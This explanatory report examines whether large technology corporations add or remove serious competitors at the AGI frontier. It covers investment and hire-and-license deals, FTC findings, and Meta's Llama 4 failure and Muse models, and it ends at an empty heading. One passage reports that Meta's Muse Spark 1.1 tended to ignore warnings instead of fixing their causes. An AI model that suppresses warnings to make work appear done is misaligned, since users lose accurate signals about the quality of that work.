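# Large technology corporations in AGI research and the number of serious competitors

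## How large technology corporations came into AGI research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for it, and companies set different thresholds. When OpenAI (2019) announced a large investment from Microsoft, it described an AGI as a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person could. Companies aiming for AI well beyond that level often call it "superintelligence".

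In late 2026 the best models come mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. People in the field call the level of ability these models reach "the frontier" and their developers "the leading labs". Anthropic and OpenAI began as independent laboratories, while Google was already one of the largest corporations in the world when it started this work. Since 2025 several other large corporations have set out to match them, including Meta (the owner of Facebook), Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. These corporations may have increased the number of companies that can challenge the leaders, or they may have reduced it by buying companies and hiring people that would otherwise have become challengers. The answer depends on what it takes to build a frontier model and what counts as a challenger.

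### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between these units, which are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no particular use.

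Post-training then prepares the base model for practical use. Developers may train it on examples from one field, such as medical images. They also use reinforcement learning, which gives the model positive feedback for good outputs and negative for bad ones. People can provide that feedback by ranking answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers instead, which is cheaper. Improvements used to come mostly from larger models and more data, but since the start of 2025 a growing share has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

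A developer can keep a model's weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. Meta's Llama series was for some years the best-known family of these open-weight models. A company that downloads one can offer a respectable AI product without doing any pretraining. Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot by itself advance the state of the art.

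To train and run models, a developer needs compute (chips, data centres and electricity), researchers, data and money. A cloud company told staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, that the quality of results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources". The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) includes this remark and is the fullest public account of the early deals between corporations and labs. According to the report, Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), or roughly 112 million novels. A corporation with a large social network has an advantage in data because its users write some of the training material.

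Estimates of how much money a developer needs differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, and that he expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Developers publish little about their costs, so outsiders cannot determine which estimate is right. Nearly every university and most startups could not afford even the lower figure. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that because training is a very large fixed cost and serving one more customer costs little, the business favours companies that can pay the fixed cost and spread it over the most users. Large technology corporations are better able to do this than anyone else.

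### What counts as a serious competitor

However much it spends, a company counts as a serious competitor in this report only if it trains its own models from scratch, keeps its best models within months of the frontier, controls enough compute to train the next generation, and decides independently of its rivals what to build and when to release it.

In mid-2025, Microsoft had the compute expected of a serious competitor, but the leading models in its products were OpenAI's. *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, an assessment in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, rated Microsoft's infrastructure "Very Good", ahead of Meta's and Amazon's and behind only Google's. It listed Microsoft's model as "None" and its partner as OpenAI. "None" here refers to leading models. The FTC had noted in January 2025 that Microsoft, like Amazon and Google, also developed AI models of its own. Microsoft's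 independence was less clear. It set its own strategy, but Stratechery warned that without other suppliers it risked total dependence on the decisions of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

OpenAI, by contrast, trained leading models on Microsoft's computers for much of its history. Counting companies by their data centres would include Microsoft and leave OpenAI doubtful, while counting by models would do the opposite. The fourth test is the hardest to apply from outside because the contracts that might limit a lab's freedom are mostly confidential. FTC staff read several of them but could publish their findings only in aggregated or anonymous form.

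### Four ways in

A corporation can enter AGI research by building its own laboratory, hiring researchers and giving them chips. It can also buy a company that already has the researchers. It can invest in a lab that remains formally separate, usually in return for shares and a promise that the lab will rent the investor's computers. Or it can make a hire-and-license deal, in which it hires a startup's founders and key staff and pays to license its technology, while what remains of the startup stays outside the corporation.

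The four methods affect the number of competitors differently. A new laboratory adds one if it succeeds. A purchase may only change a lab's owner, or it may end the lab as a separate organization. An investment can sustain a lab that would otherwise run out of money, but the lab loses some independence. A hire-and-license deal strengthens the buyer and usually leaves the startup too weak to train large models. Most of the large corporations have used more than one of these methods, and Google has used all of them.

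### Building and buying, 2011 to 2015

Google began by building its own research team, Google Brain, in 2011 to work on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Facebook followed in December 2013 with a new AI centre in partnership with New York University, led by the NYU professor Yann LeCun (*Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab*, 2013). Facebook wanted to make use of its huge store of data.

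A month later Google bought DeepMind, a London startup that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in 2010 to work towards general AI. Google confirmed the purchase but would not comment further, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Press reports put the price between $400 million and somewhat over $500 million. Facebook had also shown an interest in the company, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* (2014).

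Hardly any outsiders described Google's purchase of DeepMind as a step towards AGI. Kopytoff (2014), in *Fortune*, presented DeepMind as a way for Google to predict what its users wanted before they asked. A small group in California took the ambitions of DeepMind's founders more seriously. On 25 May 2015 Altman, then head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence made public through a lawsuit between the two men and OpenAI's own publications. OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015.

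The emails show how much the large corporations already influenced OpenAI's funding and pay. Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had joined, and OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Two months later, Greg Brockman, one of the founders, listed what competitors paid. One researcher OpenAI hoped to recruit was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock. OpenAI was offering new staff $175,000 and an annual bonus of $125,000. It could recruit for less because some good researchers cared about the mission or disliked the idea of Google developing AGI alone.

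### Compute changes the terms, 2016 to 2019

A nonprofit could compete for researchers on those grounds, but not for chips. At first this seemed to matter little. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, that top people produced them, and that massive clusters of computers helped but played "a less important role".

By June 2017 he had changed his mind. He wrote that large clusters had once been useful mainly for running many experiments side by side, so an academic lab could keep up with Google. Engineers had since learned to join hundreds of chips for a single experiment, which raised the minimum cluster size needed to compete by a factor of 10 to 100. In July he estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that most AI developers use, and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600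 and wanted 5,000. The Google and Facebook figures are an outsider's guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if they were far off.

OpenAI (2024) published these emails to show that Musk, who was suing it, had wanted a for-profit company. OpenAI chose emails that support its side of the case, but they date from 2017 and are consistent with what it did next. Its leaders concluded that AGI would need billions of dollars for compute. Musk left the board in February 2018 after failing to get control, and in March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take money from investors, with a cap on their returns.

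Corporations that owned data centres were the obvious investors in OpenAI, and Microsoft had been interested for some time. In September 2016 Altman had forwarded draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of compute for $10 million. Microsoft's later decision to invest a billion dollars was at least partly due to alarm at how far it had fallen behind. On 12 June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), which became public as an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google, describes Microsoft's attempt to reproduce BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million weights. Even with Google's design to work from, Microsoft needed about six months because its infrastructure was not good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six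 months before that, which gave it a year to put BERT into its products and move on to larger projects. Scott judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied the same day that this was why he wanted "to do this".

Forty days later, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing power and did not want to become a product company to earn it, so it would license some of its technology, with Microsoft as preferred partner. Most of Scott's four-page email is redacted, and Microsoft did not comment when *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) reported on it, so the company may have had other motives. The visible part shows that in 2019 one of the richest software companies in the world,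 with very good engineers, did not believe it could catch up quickly on its own.

### After ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the investment began to look cheap. Google, which had invented much of the underlying technology, was now visibly behind. In April 2023 it merged Google Brain and DeepMind into one unit under Hassabis, a move that Alba and Love (2023) described as Google's latest effort to keep from falling behind. In a note that Google DeepMind (2023) published, Hassabis told employees that the new unit had to work faster and make decisions more simply. If Sutskever's information in 2017 was right, having two laboratories had also left DeepMind short of computers, because Google Brain used up DeepMind's share when it ran its neural networks. The merger shortened the list of labs but did not reduce the number of serious competitors, because both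 teams already had the same owner and could not have made decisions independently of each other for long.

Other corporations followed Microsoft in investing in AI labs, mainly Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. According to public reports collected by FTC staff, by the end of 2024 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic, although Google had its own frontier lab. The labs had to spend a large part of each investment on the investor's cloud services. Vipra and Korinek observed in 2023 that every private developer of the most advanced models had links to an established technology giant.

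Large corporations began making hire-and-license deals with AI startups in 2024. Microsoft made one with Inflection in March, Amazon with Adept in June, and Google with Character.AI in August. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, went on to run Microsoft's consumer AI business. He had earlier co-founded DeepMind and joined Google when it bought the company.

Throughout these years, Meta built its models in-house without partnering with an outside lab, and from 2023 it gave away the weights of its Llama models. Musk returned to AI development in March 2023 by starting xAI, a direct rival to OpenAI. SpaceX later absorbed xAI.

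### From funding models to building them

At the end of 2024, Google was the only very large corporation that clearly had both the data centres and the leading models. Microsoft and Amazon had the data centres but relied on partners for the best models. In mid-2025, Stratechery still rated Amazon's own model "Poor" and Meta's "OK", a few months after Meta disappointed developers with Llama 4.

Over the following year and a half these companies changed course. Meta rebuilt its laboratory around expensive new recruits, and Microsoft and Amazon, while keeping their stakes in the labs, put more effort into building their own large models. They had reason to, because a corporation that buys its models from a partner can lose access to them or find the partner competing for its customers. By 2025 Microsoft's relations with OpenAI had become visibly strained.

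They were also entering at a far higher price than the founders of the field had expected. In 2017 Sutskever thought that AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly that much in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending isn't quite comparable with Sutskever's figure, because it also covers running models for customers. But a newcomer has to pay the whole bill to keep up with Anthropic, and very few companies can do so from their own profits.

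## Four views of what their entry does to the number of rivals

People disagree about how these corporations' entry affects the number of rivals, though few doubt that they can afford to try. Their entry could add challengers, or it could fail and leave two or three leaders to pull away from everyone else. It might also make little difference, because lower-cost developers stay close behind the leaders anyway. Some of the corporations own shares in the leading labs and rent computers to them, so their entry may add fewer independent rivals than it appears to. Several people in this debate hold parts of more than one view.

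### Corporations add rivals because they can afford to lose money

One view is that the entry of large corporations increases the number of serious rivals. A frontier model costs a great deal before it earns anything, and a startup has to keep persuading investors to cover the gap. A corporation can cover it with profits from advertising, software or online retail. It also owns data centres or knows how to build them, and it can offer a finished model to an enormous number of existing users. It has a reason to persist through failures, since it would rather not depend on a supplier. If several corporations keep spending for these reasons, some should reach the frontier.

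Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, made much of this case to investors on an earnings call in 2026. He said AI was already improving Meta's apps and advertising. He also expected new revenue from personal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user) and from businesses, which might pay for access to Meta's models or rent its computers. *License to Chase the AI Frontier*, from the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, calls these new sources nascent at best. The advertising gains still support the argument, because they mean some of Meta's spending on AI pays off even if its models never lead.

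In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, give Meta the best chance of catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. They note that Meta has far more money than either lab and, unlike Google, does not have to share its chips with a cloud business. They expected it to have more AI compute than either lab by the end of 2026, although part of that runs recommendations and advertising. Meta can also collect training data from its own workforce, an effort led by Alexandr Wang, whom it recruited from the data company Scale AI.

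Microsoft's motive is independence. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that his division had spent about a year on a "self-sufficiency effort". In June 2026 he presented seven new models as building blocks for superintelligence, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*. In October he told employees that a new base model, MAI-Base-2, outperformed the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the compute to train. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider story about the meeting, adds that Microsoft ran the comparison privately, using technical information it has about OpenAI's models. The test measured how well each model understands and predicts patterns in information. A good result shows that Microsoft can pretrain models well, but the company still has to turn the base model into a product that people prefer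 to OpenAI's.

Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, wrote when he joined that the company had "all the pieces to win in this AI race", listing data, search, coding, infrastructure, agents, software and the big companies that already depend on Microsoft every day. The race he describes differs somewhat from the race to AGI. Asked about AGI, he replied, "I don't understand what that means." He told GeekWire that developers would now compete more on cost, reliability, specialisation and large-scale deployment than on benchmark scores, and his team is building a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic from the clinic's data. A company could do very well in these areas without ever being a serious competitor at the frontier.

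Much the same applies to Amazon. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors why Amazon could succeed without a frontier model, then explained why it was building one anyway. He said an in-house model would give Amazon control over costs, over what the model learns to do best, and over the speed of development. The investor behind MBI Deep Dives suspects that Jassy uses "frontier" more loosely than most people do, and Jassy's reasons fit a cheap, dependable model at least as well as a leading one.

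More generally, the same investor argues, a corporation may have the money and still be unwilling to spend it this way. In a ranking of top model developers he looked at, founders ran every company except Google's parent, Alphabet, which founders also control. Hired managers run Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, none of which was on the list. Shareholders can easily work out what a data centre earns when customers are queuing to rent it, but valuing the second- or third-best model is much harder, so a manager who cannot outvote them will tend to sell capacity to the labs. Zuckerberg has enough control over Meta to develop models instead. But other companies have offered to rent Meta's compute for well above what it paid, which makes trying to develop a leading model less risky to begin and also easier to abandon.

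### The leaders pull away

People who expect the field to narrow think that being ahead helps a developer stay ahead. The developer with the best model wins the customers with the most demanding work. Their payments buy more compute, and the developer learns from their use where the model fails. A strong model can also do part of the research for its successor. An entrant has to match the leaders' spending without these advantages, so each dollar buys less progress.

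The investor behind MBI Deep Dives now thinks data will protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competitors over the long run, though for a long time he could not see what would. He noticed that Meta was willing to give customers its latest coding model almost free if they shared their data. He also thinks that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, may let whoever is at the frontier reach the next technology first. He suspects that competition over a basic technology can be settled early, noting that Android came out only a year after the iPhone. That example also supports the other side, since Android came from a large corporation that entered second and did extremely well.

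Kan and colleagues explain that data matters so much at present because models now practise whole tasks in reinforcement learning, such as fixing a fault in a large program. A useful task has to resemble real work and be hard enough that the model often fails, but not so hard that it never succeeds. Leading labs will pay $5,000 or more for one good coding task. Recordings of people doing their jobs are valuable because they show what real tasks look like and help developers write the rules for grading the model's attempts.

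But a rich company can buy such data or make it. Anthropic bought coding tasks from startups more aggressively than any other lab, and Meta has assigned about 3,000 engineers to write tasks full-time. If that works, a lack of data won't keep a determined corporation out. The leaders have a lasting advantage only if the most useful data comes from customers who are already using the best model.

In July 2026 Kan and colleagues wrote that the frontier felt increasingly like "a two horse race between OpenAI vs Anthropic". They judged that Google had faded after brief success, and that Microsoft had lost its early lead in coding assistants and made poor use of its access to OpenAI's technology. They also said that SpaceX was selling its computing capacity to competitors and that the Chinese labs had too little compute to reach the frontier. Most of these failures have separate causes, so they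 are weaker evidence of a narrowing field than a general tendency for leads to grow would be. Kan and colleagues still think spending can improve a company's position. They consider it very possible that Meta will overtake Google within six months, though they don't expect it to equal the two leaders before the end of 2026 even if everything goes well.

Legal scholars and economists had reached a similar conclusion some years earlier by different reasoning. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued that AI has the features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. They cited the same high fixed costs as Vipra and Korinek, and added that every user supplies data that improves the product and attracts more users.

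### Followers keep the field wide

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law review essay by a philosopher and a law professor, replies to Narechania and Sitaraman. It accepts that only three or four companies work at the frontier but denies that they are the whole market. It argues that better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability. Extra compute brings diminishing returns, so a developer with much less of it can still train a model that is only somewhat worse. Since reinforcement learning became the main source of progress, developers have depended less on data from users and more on practice environments that their own engineers build. A follower can therefore match today's best model in about six months at a fraction of the cost, and a leader can charge high prices only for what the newest models alone can do.

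If this is right, the large corporations matter less than their budgets suggest. Goldstein and Salib list Meta as a follower alongside DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of models, and others could take its place. They also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, even though in 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the transformer, the network design its researchers had just invented and modern language models now use. In their view, a corporation's wealth still need not determine which company leads.

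Goldstein and Salib ask whether AI companies can overcharge their customers or sell them poor products. A model that arrives six months late is a real alternative for most customers, because they can wait. But six months may not be a small gap between developers trying to build AGI, particularly if the leader can use its model to speed up its own research. On this point, their argument directly conflicts with the case for a narrowing field.

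### Ties rather than rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google partly with money from other large corporations, which raises doubts about how independent they are. Goldstein and Salib reply that capital always comes from earlier successes, that no investor owns or controls either lab outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate. People who worry about such ties are less sure that formal independence is enough. A corporation that owns part of a lab gains when the lab's value rises, and one that rents it computers gains when the lab grows. Such a corporation has less reason to defeat the lab, and its contracts may give it some influence over the lab. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic as full rivals would then overstate the number of independent competitors.

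The FTC's January 2025 staff report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It draws on information that the FTC ordered the labs and their investors to provide, with documents up to September 2024. Staff found that the investors held significant equity and some revenue-sharing rights. They also cited press reports that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was capped at $92 billion and that Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic.

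Some of the contracts went beyond finance. At least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions, and at least one in effect stopped the lab from releasing a new model on its own service before it was available on the investor's cloud. Labs also tended to spend the money they received on the investor's cloud. Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, according to public reports. One cloud company noted internally that building data centres for its partner carried little risk, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the lab ran out of money. Switching clouds was also slow. OpenAI agreed to move its work to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.

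FTC staff found that the partnerships gave investors access to the labs' model specifications and development methods, and in one case regular revenue figures. At least one partnership placed employees of one company inside the other. At least one investor planned to distill its partner's models, with permission, by training its own models on their outputs.

How this affects the number of rivals depends on what the investor does with the knowledge, and internal documents show two different approaches. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete, so the partnership helps prepare a future rival. Executives at the same or another cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a lab, in which case the investment takes the place of a rival model.

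FTC staff did not decide whether the partnerships reduce competition. They wrote that the question was beyond the report's scope and that answering it would require facts from companies outside the study. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said that such partnerships can lock labs in and deprive startups of what they need, according to the FTC press release. All five commissioners voted to let staff issue the report, though Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented in part. Steidler, in *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, concluded that the agency had looked for harm and found nothing. The report does not contain a finding of harm, but staff had not done the analysis that could have produced one.

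The report's influence on policy is also unclear. Khan's term as chair ended within days of its release. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025) treated the report and the commissioners' statements as a guide to what the incoming majority would do. Seven months later, Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a review by another law firm, still called the report's significance uncertain.

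The ties have since grown and reached new companies. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in its 2026 financial year, which MBI Deep Dives puts at nearly a quarter of the revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. SpaceX entered AI with its own lab, and in April 2026 it agreed to supply Anthropic with $45 billion of compute, according to ProMarket. A corporation can evidently enter the field to compete with a company and end up earning large sums from it.

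### Where the views are compatible

Some of the disagreement arises because one side counts only the leading developers and the other counts every usable alternative. Both counts can be right at the same time, since a market can have two developers at the frontier and a dozen a few months behind. Kan and colleagues, for example, describe Chinese labs as too short of compute to lead, but also report that open-weight models from two of them beat Meta's first new model on most benchmarks.

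Other differences are a matter of timing. Kan and colleagues see two leaders now and think Meta could join them. The cloud company with the "bridge" expected to be dependent for a while and competitive later. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and also builds models that compete with it. Suleyman told Fortune that Microsoft had "a best-of-both environment", in which it could pursue its own superintelligence and still work closely with OpenAI. This arrangement may be stable, or it may last only until Microsoft's models are good enough to take customers from OpenAI, which would reduce the value of Microsoft's stake. According to 凤凰网, that stake may be worth more than $100 billion.

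The views cannot all be true of the same companies over the same period, however. If the leaders' advantages compound, followers should fall further behind and entrants should find that the same money buys less each year. If followers can stay within six months, the leaders' advantages are not compounding by much. The disagreement comes down to five questions:

- Can money buy a place at the frontier? Anyone who expects corporations to add rivals has to show that at least one can turn cash, chips and expensive recruits into a leading model. Meta is the clearest test, because it is trying without a leading lab as a partner.
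- Is a corporation a rival of a lab that it funds or supplies? Microsoft, Amazon, Google and SpaceX all do business with labs whose models compete with their own, so the answer could change the count by several companies.
- Does hiring a startup's team remove a competitor? Entrants need experienced researchers, and there are few of them. Meta, for example, recruited a co-founder and several early employees of the startup Thinking Machines. A new laboratory adds nothing to the total if building it finishes off another one.
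- How far do costs limit the field? Training bills keep rising, but so does the revenue that can pay them. The number of developers that can survive depends on which grows faster.
- How close can followers stay, and for how long? A steady gap of a few months would keep many developers in contention. A gap that widens as AI takes over more of the research would leave them competing for customers but not for AGI.

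## Whether money and hiring can buy a place at the frontier: the case of Meta

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed developers even though the company had spent about $39 billion the year before on capital expenditure, mostly data centres and chips. Over the next eighteen months it hired a new research team, built one of the largest AI data centres in the world and released a new family of models called Muse. In October 2026 the best Muse model came within two points of the leader on a widely used independent index. Two weeks later the company that runs the index revised it, and Meta came out much further behind.

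### Why Llama 4 failed

*Muse Spark* (2026), by the company Artificial Analysis, reports that Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, the two Llama 4 models developers could download, scored 18 and 13 points on its Intelligence Index. The index combines the results of the same tests, run on every major model, into one score. Behemoth, a larger model from which Meta distilled the other two, was the worse failure. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) attributes that failure to design choices, data and management.

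One mistake concerned attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the ones before it. The computation this requires grows with the square of the text's length. To save memory, Meta divided the text into blocks and, in most of the network, limited attention to earlier tokens in the same block. Long reasoning spans many blocks, so the model kept losing track of its earlier steps. Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem.

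Another concerned how Behemoth divided its work. Like most large models, it contained many sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process any given token. Normally a small component called a router picks the experts for each token. Meta at first let the experts pick the tokens instead, which spreads the work evenly during training. But a model answering a user produces one token at a time, which leaves the experts almost nothing to choose from. Meta switched to the normal method partway through training, and Patel and colleagues believe the result was clearly worse than a model trained that way from the start.

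In the middle of the run, Meta also switched from training on public collections of web pages to text from its own web crawler, and then struggled to clean the new text and remove duplicates. Its researchers disagreed about which direction to take, nobody had the authority to decide, and some design choices went into the final run without separate tests. Patel and colleagues were writing from outside the company and may have some of this wrong, but if their account is even roughly right, more chips would not have fixed Behemoth's problems.

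Llama 4 is good evidence that a rich company can't reach the frontier just by spending money. It is weaker evidence that such a company would fail if it made the frontier its priority. Meta told investors in early 2025 that most of its capital expenditure still supported its core business of advertising and social media.

### What Meta bought

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder, became Meta's chief AI officer, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Kan and colleagues write "investment" in quotation marks because they think Meta wanted Wang and the best people from Scale's evaluation team, which had helped to create Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert questions. Patel and colleagues saw the deal as a direct response to the poor data and testing that had hurt Llama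 4.

Meta also spent more than $1 billion to buy out the venture fund of Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Daniel Gross, who had been running Ilya Sutskever's startup, Safe Superintelligence. By the end of June it had reportedly recruited at least 14 researchers, mostly from OpenAI.

According to Patel and colleagues, Meta's typical offer to a researcher was worth $200 million over four years, about a hundred times what the researcher's peers earned, though elsewhere in the article they give a range of $200 million to $300 million. They also report that some leaders at OpenAI refused offers from Meta of a billion dollars or more. These figures come from SemiAnalysis's own reporting and describe what Meta offered, which may differ from what it paid. The price of the Scale deal is much more certain. The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic*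 (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, also puts it at about $14 billion.

Even with its money, Meta could not recruit or keep everyone it wanted. Zuckerberg reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, and both turned him down, although Meta later hired people from each. In April 2026 Meta recruited three people who had worked on OpenAI's computing infrastructure, but one had quit by July over the culture of Meta's infrastructure organisation, according to Kan and colleagues.

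The best-known departure was Yann LeCun's. He had led Facebook's AI centre when it opened in 2013, and in November 2025 he announced that he was leaving to start his own company. He had argued for years that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, so his exit is weak evidence about Meta's ability to build good ones, but it does show how completely the company had committed to them.

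Wang also faced criticism inside Meta. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with current and former employees and Wang's associates, describes complaints about his experience, early problems with the research and difficult internal politics. He was 28 when he took the job, and he came from a data company, not a research laboratory. In March 2026 Meta created a separate engineering unit to work alongside Wang's division on data for its models. Fortune (2026) reported that many people saw the unit as a hedge that would ensure Zuckerberg got useful products while Wang pursued superintelligence.

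Kan and colleagues think Meta's work on data is now one of its strengths. Meta records its employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. After staff objected, it strengthened the privacy protections and let them pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time. Meta also has 3,000 engineers writing tasks, an operation similar in size to that of Mercor, one of the largest sellers of such work. Mercor's experts logged about 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 4,800 people working full-time. Meta could draw on another 70,000 employees.

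### Prometheus and the bill for compute

Meta told recruits that they would have more compute per researcher than anywhere else. Much of that compute is at Prometheus, a site in Ohio. Meta originally planned for the site to draw about one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and within two years had expanded the plan to more than three gigawatts.

To build quickly, Meta put some of the chips in light, tent-like structures without backup diesel generators. The local grid could not supply enough electricity, so a contractor began building two 200-megawatt gas-fired power plants on the site. Prometheus consists of 27 data centres on six campuses. Five campuses lie within 6 kilometres of each other and the sixth is 75 to 80 kilometres away. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, and a signal takes 1 to 10 microseconds within one part of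 a data centre but at least 500 microseconds to travel 100 kilometres. Meta can therefore keep pretraining in one region, since it requires the chips to stay in step, and spread reinforcement learning over many sites, since it lets the machines work more independently.

Meta is building four more sites of at least a gigawatt each. According to its annual results, its capital expenditure was about $28 billion in 2023, $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025. In July 2026 it said AI-related investment could reach $145 billion that year. Part of this spending goes to recommendations and advertising, but Kan and colleagues estimate that the sites they can assign to Wang's division alone give it training compute comparable to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through 2026 and 2027.

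The famous pay offers look small next to these sums, and a company that can afford the data centres can easily afford the researchers too. If all 14 early recruits had accepted $200 million, they would have cost Meta $2.8 billion over four years. Together with the Scale deal and the venture fund, that comes to about $18 billion, or an eighth of what Meta might spend on AI in 2026 alone.

### Muse Spark catches up, on some tests

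Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4, and kept its weights private, unlike those of the Llama models. Artificial Analysis gave it 52 points, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and judged that Meta had essentially closed the gap to the frontier in a single release.

That was too generous, because part of the jump from 18 to 52 points came from adopting a method that was by then standard. The Llama 4 models that scored 18 answered at once, without the long step-by-step reasoning that other developers had already added. Muse Spark's results were also uneven. On a test of real office tasks, scored like chess ratings, it reached 1,427 against 1,676 for GPT-5.4. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, it scored 42.5, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored above 76, as VentureBeat noted. Meta's own figures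 were also slightly higher than the independent ones. It reported 42.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, while Artificial Analysis measured 39.9%.

Kan and colleagues point out that by one standard Meta had gone backwards, since two of the Llama 3 models had each been the best open-weight model when they came out. But they think Meta's rate of improvement matters more than where it stood in April, because a company that replaces its whole team should expect a bad year. Meta's claim that it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute is some evidence of a real technical gain, though the company was comparing its own models.

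Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports Meta's claim that the model surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gives it 51 points on a revised index, up from 43 for the first Muse Spark. That was a large gain in three months, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 60 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 59. SemiAnalysis tried the model before its release and found it about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 for general work. Some SemiAnalysis engineers noticed that it tended to ignore warnings instead of fixing their causes, and the firm did not plan to move any of its own work to the model.

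In early September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on the Intelligence Index and took third place, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). This version was available only to selected partners. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the largest part of the improvement over Muse Spark 1.2 came from a test of banking tasks, on which Meta's score rose from 35% to 52%. A company can rise several places on a combined index by doing much better on one part of it.

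### Muse Wonder and the models of November

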